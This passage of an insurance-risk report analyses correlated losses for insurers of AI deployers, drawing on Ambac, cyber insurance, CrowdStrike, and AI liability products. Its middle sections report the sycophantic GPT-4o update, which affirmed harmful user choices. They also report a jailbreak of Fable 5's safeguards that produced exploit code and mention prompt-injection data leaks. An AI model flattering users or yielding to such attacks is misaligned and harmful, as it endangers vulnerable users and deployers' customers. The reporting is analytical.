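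Ambac's shareholders blamed poor underwriting, alleging in Kaplan Fox's *Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2008) that the company had secretly loosened its standards to increase short-term profits. These are claims from one side of a lawsuit, but Ambac's losses on CDOs of other CDOs make its judgment on those deals hard to defend. Its guarantees on pools of corporate loans had held up much better, so any underwriting failure was probably concentrated in mortgages.

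Ambac attributed the losses on its direct mortgage guarantees to causes including weak lending standards, falling house prices and possible misrepresentation or fraud. During 2008 it searched the loans for broken promises about their quality, which could entitle it to make the lenders buy them back. Ambac had an interest in blaming lenders, but it may well have been partly right. Limits on each issue can miss this risk too, because a careless lender can supply loans to many pools and cause losses in all of them.

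Thin capital made the damage worse. Ambac's net losses for 2007 and 2008 came to $8.8 billion, about 1.4 times its equity at the end of 2006. With 50% more equity, Ambac could have absorbed them, although it might still have lost its triple-A rating.

The rating agencies also deserve some blame. They considered correlations between the risks that Ambac insured, and S&P reaffirmed Ambac's triple-A rating in February 2008 after testing it against severe mortgage losses, but downgraded the company later that year. An insurer or rating agency can therefore recognize a common cause of losses and still badly underestimate how much it could cost.

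A limit on total exposure to US home loans would have reduced the damage under any of these explanations. Poor underwriting and dishonest lending can raise the loss rate, but a limit caps the amount to which that rate applies. By the end of 2007, the contracts in the first two rows of the table had lost about 19% of the amount guaranteed. If Ambac had been allowed only $6.2 billion of such contracts, equal to its 2006 equity, the same loss rate would have cost it $1.2 billion instead of $5.6 billion.

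Such a limit would have been expensive in good years. The lines of business that Ambac decided to abandon in 2008, which included mortgage securities and CDOs, had brought in 41% of its premiums in 2006. New York's law gave Ambac no reason to forgo any of this income, because the company could comply by comparing each issue with its capital and adding up its guarantees by type, without calculating how much it would lose if house prices fell nationwide.

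## Cyber insurers and the software their clients share

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failures, and it is the closest existing business to insuring AI deployers. Each policy has its own limit, but thousands of policyholders run the same software. Cyber insurers have known about this shared exposure for at least 20 years, whereas New York's rules for bond insurers did not account for the housing market.

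### Why a dominant platform makes cover expensive

In 2002 insurers collected only $60 million to $120 million in cyber-insurance premiums, although computer viruses and worms were causing billions of dollars of damage a year. Böhme (2005), in *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, blamed the small market on the dominance of a few computer platforms, because one virus can hit all the clients that run the same system.

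In Böhme's model, each client loses a fixed amount with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. A number ρ, from 0 to 1, sets how closely each client's loss follows a systemic event such as a virus attack. At 0 the losses are independent, and at 1 all the clients lose together. The insurer must hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin below a chosen level, and the clients pay for that capital.

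With a very large number of clients, the premium per dollar of possible loss comes to

p + k × ρ × (1 − p)

where k is the yearly return that investors want on their capital. A systemic event raises the share of clients who claim from p to p + ρ(1 − p), and the capital has to cover the difference. This formula is a reconstruction, but with k at 10% it reproduces Böhme's published results to within about 0.01.

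Clients dislike risk, so they will pay somewhat more than their expected loss. Suppose a firm with $6 million has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Its expected loss is $10,000, and with the moderate risk aversion that Böhme assumes, it will pay at most about $10,900. The insurer's capital adds $99,000 × ρ to the cost, so cover is viable only if ρ is below about 0.01. The same loss would nearly ruin a firm with $1.2 million, so that firm would pay up to $21,300, and cover would be viable up to a ρ of about 0.11.

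The table gives the highest ρ at which Böhme finds cover viable, again with moderate risk aversion.

| Chance of a loss | Client keeps 0.2 times the loss | Client keeps an amount equal to the loss | Client keeps 5 times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Cover therefore fails first for small, unlikely losses, which are exactly what a mass market would insure.

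Böhme also compared the dominant platform with a rarer one whose users fail independently. With a 10% chance of a loss and a ρ of 0.2, a user of the dominant platform pays about 11.8% of the possible loss. Users of the rarer platform pay less once the insurer has 22 of them. If ρ is only 0.01, the insurer needs 5,000 users of the rarer platform. The cheaper premium could help smaller platforms compete, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the paper, *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, but a new platform with few users wouldn't get it.

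Since then the market has grown more than a hundredfold, to nearly $15 billion of premiums worldwide in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. This growth only partly refutes Böhme, because the model assumes full cover and real insurers sell much less than that. In *Cyber insurance unpacked* (2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Currat, Perry and Yong cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's cyber losses. They think weak demand explains more of the gap than insurers' reluctance does, so correlation is probably not the main reason for it.

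*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a later paper on the same problem, separates correlation among one firm's own computers from correlation across firms, according to Cybersecurity Wiki. A limit on each policy contains only the damage within one firm.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. The company had nearly 24,000 customers in 2024, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, according to *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), a report by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. An insurer that reviewed clients one at a time would probably have counted Falcon in their favour.

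At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent a small update file to Windows computers running Falcon. The file made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20. An ordinary program would have crashed alone, but Falcon works deep inside Windows, so it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but many machines kept crashing whenever they restarted, and technicians had to delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days.

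Parametrix, an insurer that specializes in cloud failures, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage. Healthcare accounted for $1.94 billion of this, finance for $1.15 billion and air travel for $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Delta Air Lines alone put its cost at $500 million (Gorelick, 2024), which would be more than half of the air travel figure. But the modelling firm Guidewire put economic losses at only $1 billion to $3 billion, so the total is uncertain.

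Estimates of the insured loss were much lower. The table includes figures from the insurer Coalition, reported in *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024), and from the data firm PCS, reported by Carrier Management (2024). CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, gave the highest upper estimate.

| Estimate by | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
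| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber insurance worldwide |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Cyber insurance worldwide |
| Coalition | At most $960 million, perhaps under $300 million | US cyber policyholders |
| PCS | At least $250 million | Standalone cyber policies and cyber cover in blended policies |

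Guy Carpenter's range is 2% to 6% of a year's cyber premiums. In the invented AI portfolio, the shared failure cost about nine years' premiums, even at triple the original premium.

No final total of paid claims appears to be public. PERILS and CyberAcuView collect insurers' loss data and report on US cyber events that cost the industry more than $500 million, but only to subscribers (Insurance Journal, 2023). The available evidence suggests the cost to insurers was small. The large cyber insurer Beazley kept its profit guidance unchanged in the days after the outage (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). A year later, people in the industry described the financial effects as negligible (Insurance Insider US, *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*).

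US insurers' accounts for 2024 fit that description. Among the 20 largest groups in the NAIC data, claims and legal defence costs averaged about 51% of premiums, weighted by size, and no group exceeded 100%. These figures combine all cyber claims, so CrowdStrike losses can't be separated out, but losses large enough to be a disaster for insurers would have been hard to miss in the totals.

### What kept insured losses down

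Most cyber policies cover lost business only after a waiting period, typically 4 to 12 hours according to Guy Carpenter. Policies also have deductibles, and some exclude failures not caused by an attack or set a lower limit for them, according to Claims Journal's *Moody’s Eyes Downstream Impact of CrowdStrike Disruption on Cyber Insurance* (2024).

Suppose an outage costs a firm $50,000 an hour. Its policy has an 8-hour waiting period, a $250,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for accidental failures. If the firm recovers after 10 hours, it has lost $500,000, but only the last two hours count toward the claim. That $100,000 is less than the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. If the firm takes 72 hours, it loses $3.6 million. The insurer would owe $2.95 million after the waiting period and the deductible, but the limit reduces this to $1 million, or 28% of the loss.

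Many firms had no suitable cover. In Canadian Underwriter's *Why CrowdStrike insured losses weren’t as big as expected*, Patrick Barbeau of the Canadian insurer Intact explained that ordinary business interruption policies require physical damage. Intact received only "a few claims". Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover just 10% to 20% of the losses it had counted, and Artemis, a reinsurance news service, also cited large deductibles and low limits.

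Insurers do not always pay clients that report a problem. More than 200 clients of the broker Marsh warned their insurers of possible claims, according to Gorelick. In the NAIC data for 2024, insurers closed 74% of resolved cyber claims without payment. For excess policies, which pay only after a client's main policy runs out, they closed 10,802 claims without payment and 514 with payment.

Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Because nobody had attacked the computers, firms did not have to pay ransoms, restore stolen or encrypted data, or notify customers of a breach. Guy Carpenter estimated that ransomware in a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its range for the CrowdStrike outage.

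### Whether the same terms would protect an AI liability insurer

A waiting period works for an outage because the loss grows by the hour. A single answer with wrong advice can cause the whole loss at once, so a liability insurer would have to rely on a monetary deductible instead.

The effect of that deductible depends on how the policy counts claims. Suppose a deployer's model gives wrong tax advice to 10,000 customers, who lose $2,000 each, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $5 million cap. If each customer's loss is a separate claim, every claim falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. But if the policy treats the losses as one claim because they have the same cause, the deductible applies once to a $20 million loss, and the insurer pays the full $5 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify in the contract when several losses count as one claim.

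A quick repair would also help less. A crashed computer is obvious, but customers might not discover the bad tax advice until an audit two years later. Correcting the model would prevent new errors, but the deployer would still be liable for answers it had already given. Legal costs, which Guy Carpenter expected to be low for CrowdStrike, could be a large part of the total cost.

Ordinary policies mostly did not cover losses from the CrowdStrike outage because nothing had physically broken, but professional liability policies that don't mention AI may well cover bad advice from a chatbot. *Machine State of Mind*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, explains that AI that harms a firm's customers could trigger several kinds of liability policy, while a firm whose AI harms only the firm itself may have no cover.

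Low limits would still help, since an insurer can cap a liability policy as easily as a cyber policy. But the CrowdStrike outage affected under 1% of insured companies, and a defect in a popular AI model could affect a much larger share.

### Mapping suppliers and modelling their failure

Cyber insurers now buy tools that identify each client's suppliers, to find out which clients could fail together. Guy Carpenter uses tools from CyberCube and KYND to estimate which companies in a portfolio depend on a particular product. The insurer can then group its clients by supplier and add up its exposure to each supplier, much as a trade credit insurer adds up its limits on one buyer.

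Suppose an insurer finds that 300 of its clients, each with a $5 million limit, use the same cloud provider. Those limits total $1.5 billion, but an outage is unlikely to cost the insurer anything close to that. If a day-long failure hits 60% of the 300 clients and costs the insurer an average of $400,000 each after waiting periods and deductibles, it pays $72 million. That estimate depends on guesses about how long the failure lasts and how many clients it reaches, while the $1.5 billion total is certain as long as the list of clients is complete.

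Guy Carpenter's estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage shows how much judgment these models require. Its analysts searched the modelling firms' catalogues for similar hypothetical events, but some catalogues contained only malicious attacks and no accidental failures. The analysts then adjusted the events for the affected versions of Windows and CrowdStrike's market share. They counted only the business that firms lost because their own systems or a supplier's failed, and they ran the calculation at several levels of severity.

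The models' estimates differ more for medium-sized events than for extreme ones, according to Guy Carpenter. It counted five medium-sized events between May 2023 and August 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage and the attack on the health payments firm Change Healthcare. Several such events in one year could together cost insurers more than 10% of premiums, comparable to the cost of a single catastrophe.

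Currat and colleagues note that insurers get their catastrophe models from a few vendors. An error in a popular model could therefore lead many insurers to underestimate the risk from the same supplier.

Insurers also exclude some of the events they fear most. According to Currat and colleagues, these include state-sponsored attacks and systemic vulnerabilities, and many cyber policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet's basic infrastructure. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar exclusion for failures of AI model providers. An exclusion limits the insurer's loss much more reliably than scanning suppliers does, but it leaves clients without cover when many of them need it at once.

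The remaining exposure tends to be concentrated among a few reinsurers. Insurers passed 50% to 65% of cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, according to research cited by the NAIC, and five reinsurers hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market.

### The outages of 2025 and a $15 billion estimate

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025, according to Currat and colleagues. Amazon's was on October 20 and Microsoft's was nine days later. Earlier that autumn, ransomware disrupted MUSE, a check-in system that many airports share. William Altman of CyberCube told Dyson that the result was "many small-to-mid claims across dozens of cedents from one vendor outage". Cedents are insurers that buy reinsurance.

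*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports much larger losses, $5 billion to $15 billion, from an outage at "a major technology provider" in November 2025. The article attributes the figure to unnamed "industry assessments" and adds that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, cited the event as evidence of systemic exposure. It does not name the provider, but the most likely candidate is Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and had a major outage on November 18.

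The estimate almost certainly does not refer to insured losses. An insured loss of that size would have used up between a third and all of a year's cyber premiums, and insurers would have raised their prices sharply. But in June 2026, Currat and colleagues found that premium rates were falling and cover was becoming easier to get.

A total loss of $5 billion to $15 billion from the Cloudflare outage is possible but doubtful. The upper figure is nearly three times what Parametrix calculated for CrowdStrike, though Parametrix counted only the Fortune 500, and Cloudflare restored most of its service within about three hours. Even if the total is right, it is a poor guide to insurers' losses. Insurers would owe $50 million to $150 million if they covered 1% of it, and $1 billion to $3 billion if they covered 20%. The lower range is more plausible because the outage was shorter than most waiting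 periods. Until someone publishes the method behind the estimate, an insurer should not use it to set capital or prices.

### CyberCube's work on AI suppliers

CyberCube has started to treat AI companies as another kind of shared supplier. In *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026), a summary of its April briefing, the company warned that reliance on a few model providers, cloud platforms and chip suppliers makes correlated losses more likely, and urged modellers to start including those dependencies.

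Laux and colleagues developed the idea in their September report, which divides AI losses into six families, including supply chain failures. Their examples of a shared weakness include an outage at a model provider, poisoned data that several models use, and a flawed model version that many deployers rely on. AI coding tools could add another if they keep choosing the same libraries, because a bug in one library would then affect more firms.

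Laux and colleagues acknowledge that insurers can observe little. An outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, for example, but not easily what it uses it for, so a firm that drafts holiday messages with a model could look the same as one that approves loans with it. Questionnaires help, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be incomplete and soon out of date. They think insurers will eventually need to observe a company frequently from the inside, with its consent.

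A trade credit insurer can read the size of a debt from an invoice, but even if an AI insurer knows which model provider a deployer uses, it doesn't know how large a loss that provider could cause.

The report is more useful for sorting risks than for pricing them. Despite its subtitle, *A Framework for Quantifying AI-Driven Insurance Risk*, it gives no probabilities or loss estimates for the six families. CyberCube sells the kind of analysis the report recommends, though the gaps it describes are real.

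A flawed model version can lead to claims under more than one kind of policy. If it stops working, the deployers' claims will probably fall under cyber policies, but if it keeps working and gives wrong medical or financial advice, many of the claims will fall under professional liability policies, which a different department usually manages. Laux and colleagues find that cyber teams currently answer AI questions for the whole company, but don't expect this to last. Whichever team takes over, an insurer that keeps a separate total for each kind of policy could count the same model several times without adding up its total exposure to that model.

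## Two disruptions at shared AI models

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model version similar to the hypothetical flawed one that Laux and colleagues describe. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its customers within hours. No insurance claim from either event is publicly known, but both providers published detailed timelines, so we can check how much warning an insurer would have had.

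### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update on April 24 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

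During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Individually, this and other changes had looked like improvements, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

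The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on April 29 that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days.

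The evidence of harm is mostly screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. In another screenshot, the model appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. These replies could have endangered someone who was ill, but they do not show that anyone was injured.

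An injured ChatGPT user would probably sue OpenAI, so even thousands of claims would fall on one company and its insurers. Losses could build up across deployers only if the update also reached products that other firms had built on GPT-4o. It could have reached some of them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI offered developers chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the version used in ChatGPT, and suggested GPT-4.1 to those who wanted a more stable model.

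A bank whose chatbot used chatgpt-4o-latest would have received the update automatically, while a bank that had chosen a fixed version of GPT-4o would not have. Both would have truthfully told an insurer that they used GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so the first bank might not have known that its chatbot had changed.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. An insurer that listed its clients' models by name would have counted this model as two.

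At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter.

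The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found in tests that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the flaw, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to cause harm.

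On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose restrictions, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

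Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", which probably describes how many had access rather than how many relied on it. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". According to 9to5Mac, software that called Fable 5 received an error message, while new sessions in Anthropic's own products ran on the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8. A deployer's product could therefore stop working until someone switched it to another model.

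The most serious public complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued the government on June 23 and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and it argued that it could never regain the competitive position it was losing.

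That complaint is hard to accept as stated because Legion was trying to persuade a judge to set the order aside, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models still worked. ServeTheHome's milder account is easier to believe. One of its writers had to stop a software project because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the task. If the government had acted a year after Fable 5's release, far more deployers would have had products that depended on it.

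### Four kinds of failure and the policies they could trigger

A shared model can change its behaviour, contain a flaw that attackers exploit, go offline by accident, or be withdrawn on purpose. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM drew up a similar list that includes defective output, a data breach and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they concluded each would trigger different policies but did not specify which. The table gives the most likely matches.

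| What goes wrong | Example | Policy most likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour changes | The GPT-4o update | Professional liability for bad advice, or general liability for physical injury |
| Attackers exploit a flaw | Hidden instructions make deployers' agents leak customer data | Cyber, or crime if the attackers steal money |
| The model goes offline | A provider's servers fail for a day | Dependent business interruption, often part of a cyber policy |
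| The provider withdraws the model | The Fable 5 suspension | Possibly none |

Changed behaviour is the hardest of these to trace. Suppose that on April 26 a pharmacy's chatbot, which used chatgpt-4o-latest, encouraged a customer to stop taking a drug, and the customer sued a year later. The insurer would need a record of the reply and of the model version that produced it. Hinton quotes Joani Green of S-RM, who warns that "traditional logs may not be enough" to reconstruct such an event. Without better records, an insurer could pay 50 similar claims and never discover that they had the same cause.

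Exploitable flaws have so far done less damage than they could have, because security researchers discovered most of the documented ones and attackers did not exploit them at scale. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

The flaw in Fable 5 mainly endangered firms whose own software was vulnerable, whether or not they used Fable 5. An insurer could therefore face cyber claims from the misuse of a model that none of its clients had deployed. Trout and colleagues add that a new model's abilities can change everyone's risk even if the model has no flaw. An insurer that counted only the clients that deployed a model would miss both risks.

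Insurance may cover an outage but not a withdrawal, depending on the policy's wording. Dependent (or contingent) business interruption insurance covers income that a firm loses because a supplier has failed. Beazley's wording requires the cause to be a security breach or a system failure at the supplier. A crash of Anthropic's servers would probably qualify. But on June 12, Anthropic turned off two models to obey the law, without a breach or system failure, so an insurer would have good grounds to refuse the claim.

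Legion's idle developers might not have supported an insurance claim either. Beazley warns in its guidance that the salaries of idle staff may not trigger its business interruption cover, although it counts those salaries when it assesses income lost through lower sales.

If a policy did cover withdrawals, a waiting period would protect the insurer less than it did in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose a deployer loses $5,000 for every hour its product is down, and its policy has an 8-hour waiting period. If the deployer switches to Opus 4.8 within six hours, it loses up to $30,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If it needs five days to adapt and retest its product, the insured loss is $560,000 before any deductible. If no other model is suitable and it waits all 19 days, the insured loss is about $2.2 million.

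Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. A deployer that had tested a debugging tool on Fable 5 in June could therefore have got different results in July.

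### Whether an insurer could have cut cover in time

A trade credit insurer can often cancel a limit at a day's notice. To do the same for AI deployers, an insurer would need a warning before most of the harm occurred.

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| First private warning | Testers' doubts before April 24 | Amazon's report, between June 9 and June 12 |
| First public warning | Users' complaints, by April 27 | Anthropic's statement on June 12 |
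| Harm could begin | April 24 | June 12 |
| Provider's response | New instructions on April 27, old version back by about April 29 | Fable 5 restored on July 1 |

Suppose an insurer noticed the complaints about GPT-4o at noon on Sunday and gave 24 hours' notice to every deployer using chatgpt-4o-latest. The deployers' cover would have ended at noon on Monday. By then OpenAI had changed the instructions and had either started restoring the old version or was about to. Ending cover at that point would have excluded roughly the last day of a five-day problem.

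The testers' doubts came earlier, but they were private, and OpenAI considered them too weak to justify a delay. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so an insurer that cut cover whenever a tester felt uneasy might have done so several times for updates that turned out to be harmless.

The Fable 5 order took effect immediately, so deployers and insurers had no public warning. Media reports cited by Fortune (2026) say Amazon's researchers had taken their finding to the White House. But even an insurer that had seen the finding would have had to guess how the government would respond. According to The Next Web, the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

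Cutting cover would also protect an AI insurer less than a trade credit insurer, because a deployer's liability for past answers lasts longer than a buyer's debt, which usually disappears within weeks. Some liability policies cover harm that occurs during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later, so cancelling one would not remove losses from harm that had already occurred. Others cover only claims made during the period, so cancelling one could leave the deployer to pay for answers it gave while it was insured. Few deployers would want a policy that the insurer could cancel like this as soon as something went wrong.

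The trade credit remedy works best when researchers find a flaw before attackers do. The insurer could suspend cover for any deployer that kept using the affected model without a fix. That would give deployers a reason to act quickly, much as a cut in a credit limit discourages a seller from shipping more goods. But most of the benefit would come from the fix, and a deployer that heard about the flaw directly from the provider could act just as fast.

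Insurers could do wider damage if many of them cut cover at once, as critics said of trade credit insurers in 2009. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Neither of the two disruptions described here was nearly that large.

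### Backups, quick fixes and the lack of large claims

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues documented no large insured loss from a shared model. Their explicit statement about losses covers only weaknesses common to all AI models, such as a single attack that works on every provider's products. They wrote that researchers had demonstrated such attacks, but that none had persisted or caused a major loss.

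No later evidence, up to early December 2026, appears to change this. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That loss was large, but it arose from Anthropic's own conduct and did not involve a failure at its customers. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

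The lack of known claims is only moderately reassuring, because insurers rarely publicize individual claims and people harmed by bad advice can take years to sue.

Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider and that providers fix faults quickly, both of which reduce the danger. Two of their co-authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may bias the account, but both events fit it reasonably well. When Fable 5 became unavailable, deployers could turn to other providers or to Anthropic's older models, if they could accept less accurate results.

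A backup with another provider would be less useful if the government restricted several providers at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request applied to a new release, so deployers probably lost a possible upgrade rather than a model they already used.

Quick fixes limit how long a fault can produce claims. Trout and colleagues note that harm from toxic products can build up unnoticed for decades, whereas AI providers rebuild much of their technology every few months. But providers can also spread a fault quickly. OpenAI took about a day to release the faulty update and about three days to issue its first fix.

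It also helped that sycophancy was easy to notice, since users posted the model's stranger replies online. A small error in tax advice could last much longer. Suppose the 240 deployers on the shared model in the invented portfolio each give 1,000 answers a day, and a fault makes one answer in 10,000 lead to a $50,000 claim. If the provider fixes the fault in five days, the fault causes 120 claims costing $6 million. If nobody notices for 90 days, it causes 2,160 claims costing $108 million, an average of $450,000 per deployer. That is less than a tenth of the $5 million cap, so the cap would hardly reduce the insurer's loss in either case.

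## What AI insurers cap and exclude today

Several firms now sell insurance specifically for AI losses. They cap what they pay each client, much as a trade credit insurer caps its cover on each buyer, but none advertises a cap on its total losses from one shared model. Meanwhile, many insurers are excluding AI losses from their ordinary business policies.

### What "per model" means in Armilla's policies

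Armilla sells AI liability cover in the United States and Canada on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It offers limits of up to $25 million per insured and up to $5 million per model, according to its *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. The per-model limit almost certainly applies within each client's policy and so does not cap the insurers' total losses from a model that several clients share.

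Armilla's examples of insured systems include a retailer's chatbot, a lender's loan model and a procurement firm's purchasing agent. The policy lists the purchasing agent with a target for how accurately it places orders. A "model" therefore appears to mean the client's own AI system, no matter which provider's model it runs on.

A cap shared by all clients would also be very hard to sell, because if a failure hit all 240 clients sharing a $5 million cap, each would receive about $21,000. Armilla (2026) announced the $25 million as a limit per organization, and Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* describes it as a total per company. Neither mentions a limit across clients. But Armilla notes that cover depends on the wording of the issued policy, so a contract could define "model" differently.

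The definition of "model" matters even for a single client. Suppose a bank insures five agents that run on one provider's model, and a defect in that model causes a $5 million loss through each agent. The bank can claim $25 million if each agent counts as a separate model, but only $5 million if all five count as one.

The difference across clients is much larger for the insurer. If each deployer in the invented portfolio insured one system, the $600 million shared failure would breach neither of Armilla's limits.

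Armilla's technology chief, Baiju Devani, says AI will eventually create systemic events, according to Lockton Re (2026). The insurers behind Armilla may privately track their total exposure to each model provider, but no public document shows that they do.

### How AIUC and Testudo limit and price their cover

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offers up to $50 million in cover, presumably per client. Leung and colleagues report that AIUC ties this cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. To pass, a client's system must reach set scores in the quarterly tests AIUC-1 requires.

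Those tests can distinguish a careful deployer from a careless one. But AIUC-1 contains no controls for upstream model providers, according to a comparison of standards by Trout and colleagues. Two clients could therefore both pass the tests and still fail at the same time because of a fault in a model they share.

Testudo, another agent for Lloyd's insurers, has a lower limit. According to Atrium, Testudo raised its maximum to $9.25 million per insured when the insurers Atrium and QBE agreed to back it. Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE* reports that the policy covers legal costs and damages when outsiders bring claims over AI-generated output.

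Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Hailey Ross of S&P Global in February 2026 that the company can quote a price within an hour, based on the client's business, how it uses AI and "your base model provider". Testudo is the only one of these sellers publicly known to consider whose model a client uses.

However, an insurer can consider the provider when setting prices without charging for accumulation. If Testudo decided that one provider's models made fewer mistakes, it might give that provider's users a discount. More of them would then buy cover, increasing Testudo's exposure to that provider. To charge for accumulation, Testudo would have to raise the price as its total exposure to the provider grew, even if the provider's models were the most reliable available.

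### Munich Re's guarantees on AI performance

Munich Re has insured AI since 2018 through its aiSure product. One version covers firms that sell AI tools and guarantee how well they work. For example, Barker uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral, and it promises to pay lenders the difference if a valuation is wrong, according to Munich Re's *aiSure*. If Barker values a watch at $50,000 but the lender can sell it for only $40,000 after the borrower defaults, Barker owes the lender $10,000, which Munich Re covers.

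This arrangement is closer to a trade credit limit than Armilla's is, because the policyholder is the firm whose model causes the loss. If 300 lenders rely on one vendor's model and the insurer caps the vendor's total claims at $15 million, the insurer can lose at most that much, even if the model fails at all 300 lenders.

Leung and colleagues find that Munich Re limits its exposure by capping each guarantee, and so the amount each of the vendor's customers can claim. At $200,000 per guarantee, the 300 lenders could together claim $60 million unless the contract also capped the total. Leung and colleagues add that the premium rises with customers' use of the tool, and that Munich Re can learn from regular reports when several guarantees start to go wrong. Those reports could be valuable because Munich Re warns that AI keeps making the same mistake until somebody corrects it.

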